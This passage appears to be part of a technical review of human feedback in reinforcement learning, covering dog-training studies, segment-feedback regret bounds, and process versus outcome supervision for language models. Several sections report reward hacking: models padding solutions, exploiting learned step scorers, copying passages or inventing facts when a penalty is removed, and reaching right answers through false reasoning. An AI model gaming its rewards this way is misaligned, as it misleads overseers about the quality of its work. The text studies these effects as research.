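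In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this remedy on a different task, and their results partly challenge the earlier ones. They recruited 791 people to train dogs in a corridor of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to walk right from every tile, but it started beside the door and returned to that tile whenever it went through the door. To teach it about the other tiles, a participant first had to lure it left by rewarding wrong moves or punishing correct ones, and then undo that lesson. Each dog took at most 40 steps.

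| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signalling, adding up past feedback | 30–33% |
| Action-signalling, averaging past feedback | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two versions of the screen, one of which previewed how a reward would change the dog's preferences. The preview did not significantly change the success rate. The results confirm that people find short-sighted learners easier to teach. But the action-signalling learners, which people had taught easily on the path-and-garden grid, did little better than the most far-sighted reward-maximizer.

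Differences in memory probably explain much of the gap. As Chuang and colleagues point out, an action-signalling learner is a learner with γ = 0 that stores feedback differently. Their other learners replaced 90% of an old value at each update. With γ = 0, if a participant punished one of these dogs with −1 for going right and later rewarded it with +1, its value for going right rose from −0.9 to +0.81. In a learner that adds or averages feedback, the two would cancel to 0. A dog that forgets quickly has an advantage in the corridor, because the teacher has to start by giving misleading feedback. The corridor is therefore a poor test of whether people naturally use rewards as honest messages, but it does show that a learner can read feedback correctly and still be hard to correct.

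Another weakness of the comparison is that Chuang and colleagues left out dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, the average an ideal teacher needs, because they attributed these successes to luck. This removed 203 of 2,247 dogs and could have distorted the success rates if some kinds of learner had more quick successes than others.

### What silence means

Teachers often give no feedback, and TAMER, COACH and policy shaping learn nothing from that silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that silence can carry as much information as a reward. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and withhold them otherwise, so when such a trainer does nothing, the dog has probably made a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence probably means the dog behaved correctly.

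Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. The chance of misjudging an action is ε, the chance of staying silent after an action that seems right is μ₊, and the chance of staying silent after one that seems wrong is μ₋. The probability of silence is then:

after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after an incorrect action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If a trainer misjudges 5% of actions and stays silent after 10% of those that seem right (μ₊) and 90% of those that seem wrong (μ₋), silence follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones. An action that was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand is therefore 86% likely to be wrong if the trainer stays silent. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally likely after correct and incorrect actions, so it gives no information about whether the action was correct.

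To see what real trainers do, Loftin and colleagues had people teach an on-screen agent to chase away objects that approached from 12 points. They called a session balanced if the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones, reward-focused if the trainer did so only for correct actions, and punishment-focused if only for incorrect ones. In inactive sessions, the trainer usually responded to neither.

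| Trainers and agent | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Paid workers, dog | 151 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Paid workers, robot | 188 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| Paid workers, snake | 64 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Paid workers, arrow | 43 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Volunteers were reward-focused in 55% of sessions, whereas paid workers were balanced in 86%. The agent's appearance made little difference to these proportions, although the researchers had expected people to be more reluctant to punish a dog than a snake or an arrow. The type of trainer seems to have mattered more. The volunteers included members of two online dog-training communities. The paid workers earned a bonus if their agent reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything.

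An agent therefore cannot safely assume that silence always means the same thing. If it expects a trainer who only punishes and gets one who only rewards, it will take silence after a wrong action as approval. Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habits during training. Where explicit feedback has shown which action is correct, it checks how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and incorrect actions, then uses this to interpret silence in less certain cases. In their online studies, agents that took account of the trainer's strategy needed less feedback than agents that treated feedback as a number to maximize.

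### Beyond nine tiles

The evidence for reward cycles comes from very small worlds. In the path-and-garden experiments, participants had to respond after every move and gave up nothing by giving treats, and the dog had no wishes of its own. A real dog may enjoy the flowerbed or get tired of walking in circles. Loftin and colleagues used a task in which the agent's action had no effect on what it faced next, so no cycle was possible. The findings about silence and cycles therefore come from different kinds of task, and a real household would combine the two.

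The problem seems to extend beyond novices and toy grids. Ho and colleagues note that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. They also cite studies in which human learners took praise as good news about their ability when they thought the teacher did not know it. When they thought the teacher did know, they took praise badly and criticism well, presumably because praise for an easy task suggests low expectations. A learner that only collected praise would value it equally in both cases.

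People can mean several things by "right". In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked ten graduate students to judge an agent in two grid worlds, each with two equally good routes. In the world with pits, six students preferred the route that stayed further from the danger. The other four had no preference, though one of them wanted the agent to know more than one path. In the world without pits, nobody had a preference. Someone who rewards one of two good routes may therefore mean that it is safer or only that it works, and someone who punishes the other does not necessarily think that it fails.

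People who teach with words change what they say as the learner improves. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) analysed 1,040 messages from 104 pairs of people, with each pair playing ten games as teacher and learner. Teachers began by describing what the learner should have paid attention to, and moved on to praise and criticism as the learner's scores rose. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of games, descriptive feedback in 34% and direct instructions in 6%. The researchers suggest that instructions were rare because describing a whole route is harder than naming the features that make one good. This change over time fits MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, but the 2020 study did not test for reward cycles. Teachers who can say what the learner should do next may have less need to convey it through rewards.

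## How much finer feedback speeds learning, and what it costs the teacher

A learner that understands its teacher perfectly may still need thousands of judgements. Finer feedback is worth having only if the practice it saves outweighs the extra judgements the teacher must make. Theorists have calculated this saving for idealised teachers, and it depends heavily on whether the teacher gives a numerical score or just a thumbs up or down.

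### Regret as a measure of learning speed

Knox and colleagues used "regret" for how far a single clip falls short of the best behaviour. In the theory of learning, regret is usually the same shortfall added up over every episode the agent plays:

R(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

V* is the average reward per episode under the best policy, V₁ is the same average under the policy the agent used in its first episode, and K is the number of episodes. If the best policy for the cartoon dog is worth 4 points per walk and its first three policies are worth 1, 3 and 4, its regret after three walks is (4 − 1) + (4 − 3) + (4 − 4) = 4.

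An agent that learns nothing adds the same amount to its regret in every episode. A good learner's regret over K episodes typically grows in proportion to √K, so its average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. It needs four times as many episodes to halve that shortfall.

### Thumbs and totals

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* divides an episode of H steps into m segments of equal length. Each state-action pair has a fixed reward between −r_max and +r_max, which the agent cannot see. At the end of each segment, the teacher gives either a thumbs up or down or a numerical total of the segment's rewards.

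A total is the sum of the rewards in the segment, plus a small random error for each step. A thumb depends on the same sum, x, through a logistic curve:

P(thumbs up) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Christiano and colleagues used the same curve for choices between clips, but here the teacher compares the segment with zero rather than with another clip. Suppose an episode has 24 steps, and a good policy earns 1 point per step while a mediocre one earns 0.5.

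| Segments | Steps in each | Thumbs up for the good policy | Thumbs up for the mediocre policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Almost exactly 100% | 99.9994% |
| 6 | 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 24 | 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% |

A teacher who judges whole episodes gives the mediocre policy a thumbs down about six times in a million. Both policies therefore get a thumbs up almost every time, and the feedback doesn't show the agent which is better. If the teacher judges four-step segments instead, the mediocre policy gets a thumbs down 12% of the time and the good one 2%, so a few dozen verdicts start to show the difference.

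The mathematics expresses this through the slope of the logistic curve, which is 1 ÷ (e^x + e^(−x) + 2). Where the curve is nearly flat, a change in reward hardly changes the verdict. The largest possible total for a segment is H r_max / m, and the guarantee on regret grows with the square root of the inverse slope at that point. This gives the guarantee a factor of about exp(H r_max / 2m). For H = 24 and r_max = 1, the factor is:

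| Segments, m | exp(H r_max / 2m) | The same, multiplied by √m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163,000 | 163,000 |
| 2 | 403 | 571 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 18 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 24 | 1.6 | 8.1 |

The last column matters because the researchers also proved that, for some tasks and over enough episodes, any algorithm's regret must grow at nearly this exponential rate multiplied by √m. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few cuts. Going from one segment to six reduces the combined figure about 9,000-fold, while going from 12 to 24 reduces it by only about 14%.

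These figures come from a bound on regret, not from measurements. With rewards between −1 and +1 per step, an agent can lose at most 48 points in a 24-step episode, however poor its feedback. So a guarantee with a factor of 163,000 is not useful until the agent has played an enormous number of episodes.

The researchers ran an experiment for 30,000 episodes on a task with nine states, 100 steps per episode and an r_max of 0.5. Regret rose steeply as they reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1. Over that range the factor rises from about 3.5 to 72 billion, but the agent could lose at most 100 points per episode. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of the effect but cannot confirm its size.

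### Why more totals add little

With numerical totals, the guarantee barely depends on m. Suppose the random error on each step has a variance of 1. A single total for a 24-step episode then has an error variance of 24. Six totals for four steps each have an error variance of 4, but the agent has to add all six to estimate the value of the whole episode, and the error variance of their sum is again 24. Shorter segments reduce the error in each total but give the agent more totals to add, and the two effects cancel out.

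The agent still has to divide each total among the steps, which it does by comparing episodes that share some steps but not others. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* therefore starts with episodes chosen to distinguish the actions as clearly as possible. This initial phase improved on the best earlier guarantee for whole-episode totals by a factor of √H. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better as episodes get longer, whatever the number of segments. In an experiment with only three states, regret stayed almost the same for small values of m and fell slightly for large ones.

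Both halves of the result assume an idealised teacher. People do not score totals reliably. In the study by Yu and colleagues, they repeated their own score for a single action only about a quarter of the time. A score for 24 steps may also reflect one striking moment, which the theory does not model.

The model's assumption that a teacher giving thumbs up or down always compares a segment with zero may be too pessimistic. Participants in the study by MacGlashan and colleagues judged a dog's move partly by how the dog had behaved before. Suppose the teacher in the 24-step example gives a thumbs up only to episodes worth more than 18 points. The good policy then exceeds the standard by 6 points and the mediocre one falls short by 6, so they get a thumbs up 99.8% and 0.2% of the time. A single thumb for the whole episode is now almost enough to tell which policy is better. The exponential penalty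 comes from verdicts that are nearly always the same, so a teacher who raises the standard as the agent improves could avoid much of it.

### Many states and unequal segments

The original bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for a robot that never sees exactly the same state twice. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* extended them to agents that calculate each reward as a weighted sum of d known features, much as the robot arm of Losey and colleagues did. The number of features replaces the number of states, but thumbs and totals still differ in the same way. The lower limit on regret is proportional to exp(H r_max / 2m) × d × √(Km) for thumbs and to d × √(HK), which does not depend on m, for totals. If the agent also has to learn what its actions do, the guarantees gain further terms, but the exponential factor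 still appears only with thumbs.

The main experiments used 30 states, six actions, 24 steps and 20,000 episodes. As the number of segments rose from 1 to 24, regret fell substantially with thumbs but changed only mildly with totals. Because r_max was 0.1, the exponential factor fell only from 3.3 to 1.05. The experiments show that finer thumbs help even when verdicts are far from uniform, but they did not cover the range where the theory predicts the largest differences.

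The same work also lets the learning algorithm cut each finished episode into unequal segments before the teacher judges them. The guarantee then depends on the square root of a sum with one term per segment. Each term grows exponentially with the segment's length, so one long segment can make up most of the sum. For example, with 24 steps, six segments and an r_max of 1, the sum is about 340 if every segment has four steps, but about 1.2 million if five segments have two steps and one has 14. The square root is about 60 times larger for the unequal cut. In the experiments, equal segments also gave the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the cuts became more uneven.

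The researchers leave open whether equal segments are best or only look best under this method of proof. Equal segments may also suit human teachers poorly, because the natural units of a task vary in length. On a recorded drive, a cut every four seconds could split a parking manoeuvre in half and make the verdicts on both halves less reliable, an effect the model does not include. A reasonable compromise would be to follow the natural boundaries but divide any unit that is much longer than the others.

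### Whether step-by-step scores are statistically easier

In language model training, feedback on the final result is called outcome supervision, and feedback on each step is called process supervision. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) examined whether a learner needs fewer examples with process supervision when computing time is unlimited. They proved that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision requires more examples by at most a factor that grows as a power of the episode's length.

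Their learner starts with a fixed collection of N recorded episodes, each with a numerical total. It uses half of them to find the reward function whose step-by-step rewards add up most closely to the totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards for the other half and gives the result to any algorithm that expects process supervision. The extra error from using estimated rewards is at most proportional to:

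H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) ÷ N)

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often a policy under consideration takes some action in some state and how often the recordings contain that action in that state. Suppose an agent makes 24 yes-or-no choices in a row, the state is the number of the current choice, and the people who made the recordings chose at random. A policy that always chooses "yes" makes each choice twice as often as the recordings do, so C is 2. But only about one recorded episode in 17 million contains the same complete sequence of choices, so the ratio for whole sequences is about 17 million. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision depended on the ratio for whole sequences, which made outcome supervision look hopeless for long tasks.

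It is surprising that the small ratio is enough, because errors in a total can cancel out. If the estimate is 1 too high for an early move and 1 too low for a later one, every walk that contains both still gets the right total. But if other recorded walks reach or leave the tile between the two moves by a different route, they contain only one of the misjudged moves, so their estimated totals are wrong, which makes the error detectable. Errors that cancel out in all the recorded walks also tend to cancel out on new routes, so they do little harm.

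This argument fails if the two steps never appear separately in the recordings, as with the robot that grips a cup too hard only when it also tilts it. It also requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, and the reward for a step to depend only on the current state and action. Even when these conditions hold, the number of recordings needed can grow quickly with the episode length H. In the bound above, doubling H requires eight times as many recordings to keep the extra error the same.

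The conditions are hardest to meet for a language model that treats each token as an action. Its state is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and there is nothing to recombine. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the small ratio then becomes essentially the large one. Their theorem is therefore more reassuring about robots that can reach the same position in many ways than about the language models that prompted the debate, though the measured results for those models are a separate matter.

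The result also agrees with the findings on segments better than it first appears to. With numerical totals, both lines of work find that dividing the episode gives no large statistical advantage. When Jia and colleagues replace totals with choices between two episodes, their bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible totals, because these choices follow the same logistic curve as thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. In both theories, a two-option answer loses a lot of information when the differences in reward are large.

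### Learners that collect their own data

An agent that practises must also decide which episodes to try next. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this that learns only from each episode's total reward. If some fixed distribution of experience would cover every policy the agent might try, the algorithm is guaranteed to learn within at most about H times as many episodes as the guarantee for a comparable method with step-by-step rewards.

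Fitting a reward function first and then using it no longer works reliably. An agent can settle on a mistaken reward function that keeps it away from the episodes that would correct the mistake, and in the worst case it never recovers. The algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and future values together, and by favouring estimates that predict high rewards until experience rules them out.

Chen and colleagues also constructed two-step tasks in which learning from totals takes far more episodes. With a separate reward for each step, a known algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to d², where d is the number of reward parameters. With only the total, any algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Doubling d therefore multiplies the first number by four but roughly squares the second. The tasks are artificial, but they show that totals can be hard to learn from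 even when episodes are short, because two rewards that are easy to learn separately can add up to a total that gives almost no information about which actions to try.

An agent that can restart from the middle of an episode can get step-level feedback without extra work for the teacher. It tries an action, completes the task many times from there, and uses the average result to score the action. Jia and colleagues proved that an action's advantage over the policy's usual choice can safely be used as a reward, because maximizing the sum of these advantages leads to the same best policy as the original task. Using the expected total reward after each action instead can favour the wrong policy, because adding it up at every step counts the same future reward repeatedly.

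### What different judgements ask of a person

Theorists usually count verdicts as if they all cost the same. In 2021, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, classified requests for feedback by how much behaviour the person has to review and how many answers the person can give, among other properties. For attempts of 24 steps, their formulas give:

| Request | Steps to review | Possible answers |
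|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down for one attempt | 24 | 2 |
| Choose the better of two attempts | 48 | 2 |
| Rank four attempts | 96 | 24 |
| Mark which steps of an attempt were good | 24 | About 17 million |
| Demonstrate, with four controls | 0 | About 281 trillion |

One study tested the prediction that people find a request for feedback harder when it offers more possible answers and requires a longer response. In it, 72 people taught a simulated spacecraft to land between two flags, and another 72 judged captions for photographs. Each person gave feedback in four ways. Those teaching the spacecraft landed it themselves, gave a recorded landing a thumbs up or down, chose the better of two recordings, and used a slider to select the best part of one recording.

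In both tasks, the more detailed judgement took longer than judging the whole. For the landings, selecting the best part took the longest, and participants rated it the most mentally demanding and the most frustrating. Choosing between two landings took longer than giving a demonstration or a thumbs up or down, and people felt less confident about their choices. For the photographs, marking the parts of a picture that justified its caption took longer than writing a caption, choosing between two captions or giving a thumbs up or down.

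Demonstrations did not fit the prediction, because participants found them among the easiest even though they offer by far the most possible answers. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people do not consider every possible landing before they start to steer. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to effort when people can act without comparing the options first.

The measures of mental load were also inconsistent. Participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, since slower reactions suggest that the main task takes more attention. With the photographs, they reacted fastest during the task they rated hardest. The researchers suspect that people had more chances to notice the circle because they spent longer on that task.

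The study shows that asking "which part was good?" demands more of a teacher than asking "was this good?" It does not show that short segments are harder to judge than whole episodes, because the slider made people search a recording for its best part, while a teacher who receives ready-made segments only has to judge each one. A designer who wants detailed feedback may therefore do better to cut up the recording in advance. Each person answered only five questions of each kind, so the study cannot show how tired a teacher gets after a thousand judgments.

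### Checking subgoals before correcting actions

A teacher can vary the granularity of feedback. In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for tasks that divide into subgoals, in which the teacher looks closely only where something went wrong. For example, a robot leaving a building might go to the lift, take it down and then walk out.

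The teacher first checks whether the robot got out. If it did, the teacher does nothing more. If it did not, the teacher names the correct subgoal at each point where the robot chose one, then goes through the robot's subgoals in order, checking whether it achieved each one. If the robot chose a subgoal correctly but failed to achieve it, the teacher labels the right action for every step of that part. If the robot chose a wrong subgoal, the teacher stops there, because practice at reaching the wrong place would be wasted.

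Le and colleagues compared this with DAgger, in which the expert labels every step. They assumed that a check costs 1 unit and that labels cost 1 unit per step or subgoal. Leaving out the initial check, which both methods need, the ratio of their cost bounds is at most:

(subgoals + subgoals + steps per subgoal) ÷ (subgoals × steps per subgoal)

The number of subgoals appears twice because the teacher both names and checks them. A task with 20 subgoals of 20 steps takes 60 ÷ 400, or 15%, of the effort of labelling every action. A task with four subgoals of six steps takes 14 ÷ 24, or 58%. The method therefore saves the most effort on long tasks, where labelling every action is least practical.

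The researchers tested the method in mazes of 16 rooms with lava to avoid, where the shortest route took at least 45 steps. The agent's success rate approached 100% in fewer than 1,000 episodes, with only a fraction of the action labels that ordinary DAgger used. Most of those labels came early in training, because once the agent could move reliably between rooms, the teacher mainly had to tell it which room to go to next. The researchers chose how much effort to assign to each kind of feedback, so the saving depends on whether a real teacher can check a subgoal as quickly as they assumed. That is plausible when the subgoal is for a robot to stand in front of a lift, but less so when it is to "understand what the customer wants".

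In another version, the teacher labels only subgoals, and the agent learns to reach each one by reinforcement learning. In the maze, this version needed more subgoal labels than the version with action labels, because the agent took longer to learn to move and failed more often. This approach made more sense in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first room takes more than 200 actions but only four subgoals. Even a person who couldn't play the game could list the subgoals once and supply simple tests for whether the agent had reached them.

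### Ten hours of a teacher's time

To weigh faster learning against the teacher's time, suppose a teacher has ten hours to judge episodes of 24 steps, with an r_max of 1. Watching takes one second per step, and each verdict takes another two seconds, whatever the length of the segment, so an episode with m segments takes 24 + 2m seconds. These times are illustrative. Suppose also that the agent's average shortfall per episode follows the lower limits on regret, so it is proportional to exp(12/m) × √m ÷ √K for thumbs and to 1 ÷ √K for totals.

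| Segments | Episodes judged | Relative shortfall with thumbs | Relative shortfall with totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,385 | No useful figure | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1,125 | 3.5 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 900 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| 12 | 750 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 24 | 500 | 1.05 | 1.66 |

The best value in each of the last two columns is 1.00, so values cannot be compared between them. The thumbs column has no figure for a single segment because almost all 1,385 verdicts would be the same in the hardest tasks the theory covers.

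A teacher who gives thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback should judge two steps at a time. Judging every step is slightly worse because the extra judgments leave time for only 500 episodes instead of 750. A teacher who gives total scores should score each episode once.

With thumbs-up-or-down feedback, the best number of segments is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If a verdict takes less than about 1.1 seconds, judging every step becomes best. If r_max is 0.5, each verdict is less predictable, and eight segments of three steps are best. The ratios in the table are rough because the guarantee for the actual algorithm has other terms that depend on m.

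The recommendation for totals is more robust to the teacher's speed than to the teacher's accuracy. A teacher could spend up to 24 seconds deciding on one score for the whole episode before 12 quick scores became a better use of time. But the recommendation assumes that one score for 24 steps is as accurate as the sum of 24 separate scores. If people forget the beginning of an episode by the time they score it, shorter segments may be worth the extra time.

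The answer also changes if the robot's time is scarcer than the teacher's. When each attempt wears out equipment or ties up a laboratory, the number of episodes is fixed, and giving more verdicts per episode no longer reduces it. The √K term is then the same in every row, and with thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback it is best to judge every step, though this is only about 14% better than judging 12 segments.

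## Step-by-step and final-answer feedback in training language models

The ten-hour calculation was based on a person giving every verdict. In arithmetic, a program can check any number of a language model's final answers with almost no human effort. Judging the steps behind an answer takes a person, or a second model trained to do that person's job. This difference in effort has shaped how developers train language models as much as any difference in how well the two kinds of feedback work.

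### A right answer through a wrong step

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, a man called Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to work out how many masks he uses every two days. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one model's solution. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day and multiplied by 2 to get the right answer, 12, but it justified the multiplication with the nonsensical claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

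Under outcome supervision, the whole solution passes because its final answer, 12, matches the reference answer. Process supervision checks each line, so the solution fails at the second line.

| Step | Label from the final answer | Label from the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Correct | Correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

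The last label in the right-hand column is "incorrect" because it covers all the steps so far.

When a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its steps, the mistake is harmless to someone who only needs the number, but a pupil learning from the solution needs the steps to be right too. A tutoring program can automatically discard solutions with wrong answers, but it cannot easily remove these because their answers pass the check.

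### Training a model to score steps

Nobody can read every step that a model writes during training, so developers train a second language model, usually called a process reward model, to do it. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. The process reward model learned to predict the label after each step. If it gives a step labelled "incorrect" a 70% chance of being correct, training lowers that number.

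An outcome reward model has the same design, but its labels come from the final answer. It learns to predict after each step whether the solution will end with the right number.

To compare whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them, which gives the probability that no step contains an error if errors are independent. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes averaging them. The choice can change which solution ranks higher. Suppose one solution has four steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.10, while another has five steps scored 0.80. Averaging ranks the first slightly higher (0.81 to 0.80), even though it almost certainly contains a mistake, while multiplying ranks it much lower (0.10 to 0.33). But multiplying penalizes long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.98 give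 0.82, and fifty give 0.36.

Adding up the scores is even riskier if the total is used as a reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that does this. The reward for each step is the estimated probability that the solution so far leads to a correct answer, with an optional discount that gives early steps less weight. Without the discount, padding a solution from ten steps to twenty can double its reward, so the model may learn to add unnecessary steps.

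Uesato and colleagues used the scores to choose among 96 solutions to the same problem. They added up the scores of solutions that gave the same answer and picked the answer with the highest total. For example, three solutions might answer 12, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, while four answer 6, with scores of 0.3 each. A majority vote would pick 6, but this weighted vote would pick 12, because its scores total 1.9 and those for 6 total 1.2.

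### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model. In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples, generated many solutions, and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it trained on solutions written by people. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each version for wrong steps.

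| Training | How the program chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-scoring model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

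Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on written solutions, using one to four tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. It also produced far more right answers with bad reasoning. But a written solution is a demonstration, so the two methods differ in the richness of their feedback as well as its granularity. The last two rows isolate granularity better because they differ mainly in the labels used to train the scorer, and there the difference almost disappears. Annotators disagreed so often about individual steps that 4.4% and 3.5% cannot be told apart.

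The outcome reward model did so well because it had learned to check steps, although it was trained on final-answer labels. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The theorem of Jia and colleagues is consistent with that result, although its conditions rarely hold for text.

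Labelling steps made more difference on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. This was some eighty times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had collected. A fixed model generated the solutions, and a scorer picked the best of 1,860 for each problem. Using a step-scoring model solved 78% of a representative sample of test problems, compared with about 72% for an outcome reward model and about 70% for a majority vote. Labels improved the scorer more when annotators concentrated on selected solutions, especially convincing ones with wrong answers.

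These results concern choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so it could not learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, as a model trained on the scores can.

### Rewards by sentence and by type of error

Prose has no final answer to check, but its faults can still be located in particular sentences. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) first trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue web text without becoming toxic. A toxicity detector scored the text from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the score. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the score before that sentence was added minus the score after.

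If the score rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.6, and falls back to 0.5, the three sentences earn −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. These add up to −0.5, while the single reward is +0.5. For texts with the same starting score, the two totals differ by the same constant because the intermediate scores cancel, as they did when the dog's owner rewarded progress. The experiment therefore changes where in the text the model receives reward, but not which texts are best. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores of the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 after training with one per sentence.

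In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues also divided the feedback by type of error. A model wrote paragraph-length answers based on supplied passages, and annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive clauses, sentences with factual errors, and answers with missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type. For comparison, the same annotators saw four answers to each question and chose the better one in every pair.

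Annotators took about six minutes per question either to mark up one answer or to compare four, so detailed feedback took no more time per question, though it took more per answer. The detailed feedback was easier to learn from. The model for missing information correctly predicted which of two answers people would find more complete 71% of the time, while the model for overall preference correctly predicted which answer people would prefer only 57% of the time. The final gain in quality was modest. Annotators preferred answers from the model trained on detailed feedback in 30.5% of cases and answers from the model trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie.

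Removing one reward model at a time showed how easily training with the others could go wrong. Without the penalty for irrelevance, the answers grew 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. The model gave short answers and invented facts when it had no penalty for factual errors.

### Why training moved to final answers

By 2025, developers had good reasons to do without step scores in reinforcement learning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded only the outcome when it trained its reasoning model R1. A program checked final answers in mathematics against the correct ones and ran tests on code. OpenAI has not published its training method. The suggestion in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that OpenAI also used step scores is a guess based on the company's earlier research.

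DeepSeek gave three reasons for its choice in its January 2025 report on R1. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models were not good enough and labels from people could not keep up with the scale of training. Third, a learned step scorer invites reward hacking, in which the model games the feedback, and retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

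Step-by-step feedback is hard to scale. One pass through 10,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem and 20 steps per solution, produces 3.2 million steps, four times the number of labels OpenAI collected for its whole study.

Developers can avoid human labels by having the model complete the solution several times from each step and calculating the share of these completions, called rollouts, that reach the right answer. With 16 rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 12 percentage points. It also measures whether a step leads to the right answer rather than whether the step is correct, and a scorer trained on these labels learns to do the same. Tyrion's second step includes the false claim that "there are 2 days in a day", but it will get an excellent score because the solution already contains the number 12 by then and nearly every rollout will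 end with 12.

Training on outcomes also gives some feedback on steps without any scorer. R1's training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), generates several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of four answers begin with step A and are both right, while the other two begin with step B and only one is right. The average reward is 0.75, so a right answer gets +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75. (The full method also divides by the spread of the rewards.) Step A gets +0.25 twice, for a total of +0.5, while step B gets +0.25 and −0.75, for a total of −0.5. Whenever answers share an opening, the feedback on that opening therefore depends on how its continuations turned out, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues. The paper also notes that step scores calculated from outcomes don't require laborious labelling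 and are less open to reward hacking than those of a learned scorer.

### Long tasks in 2026

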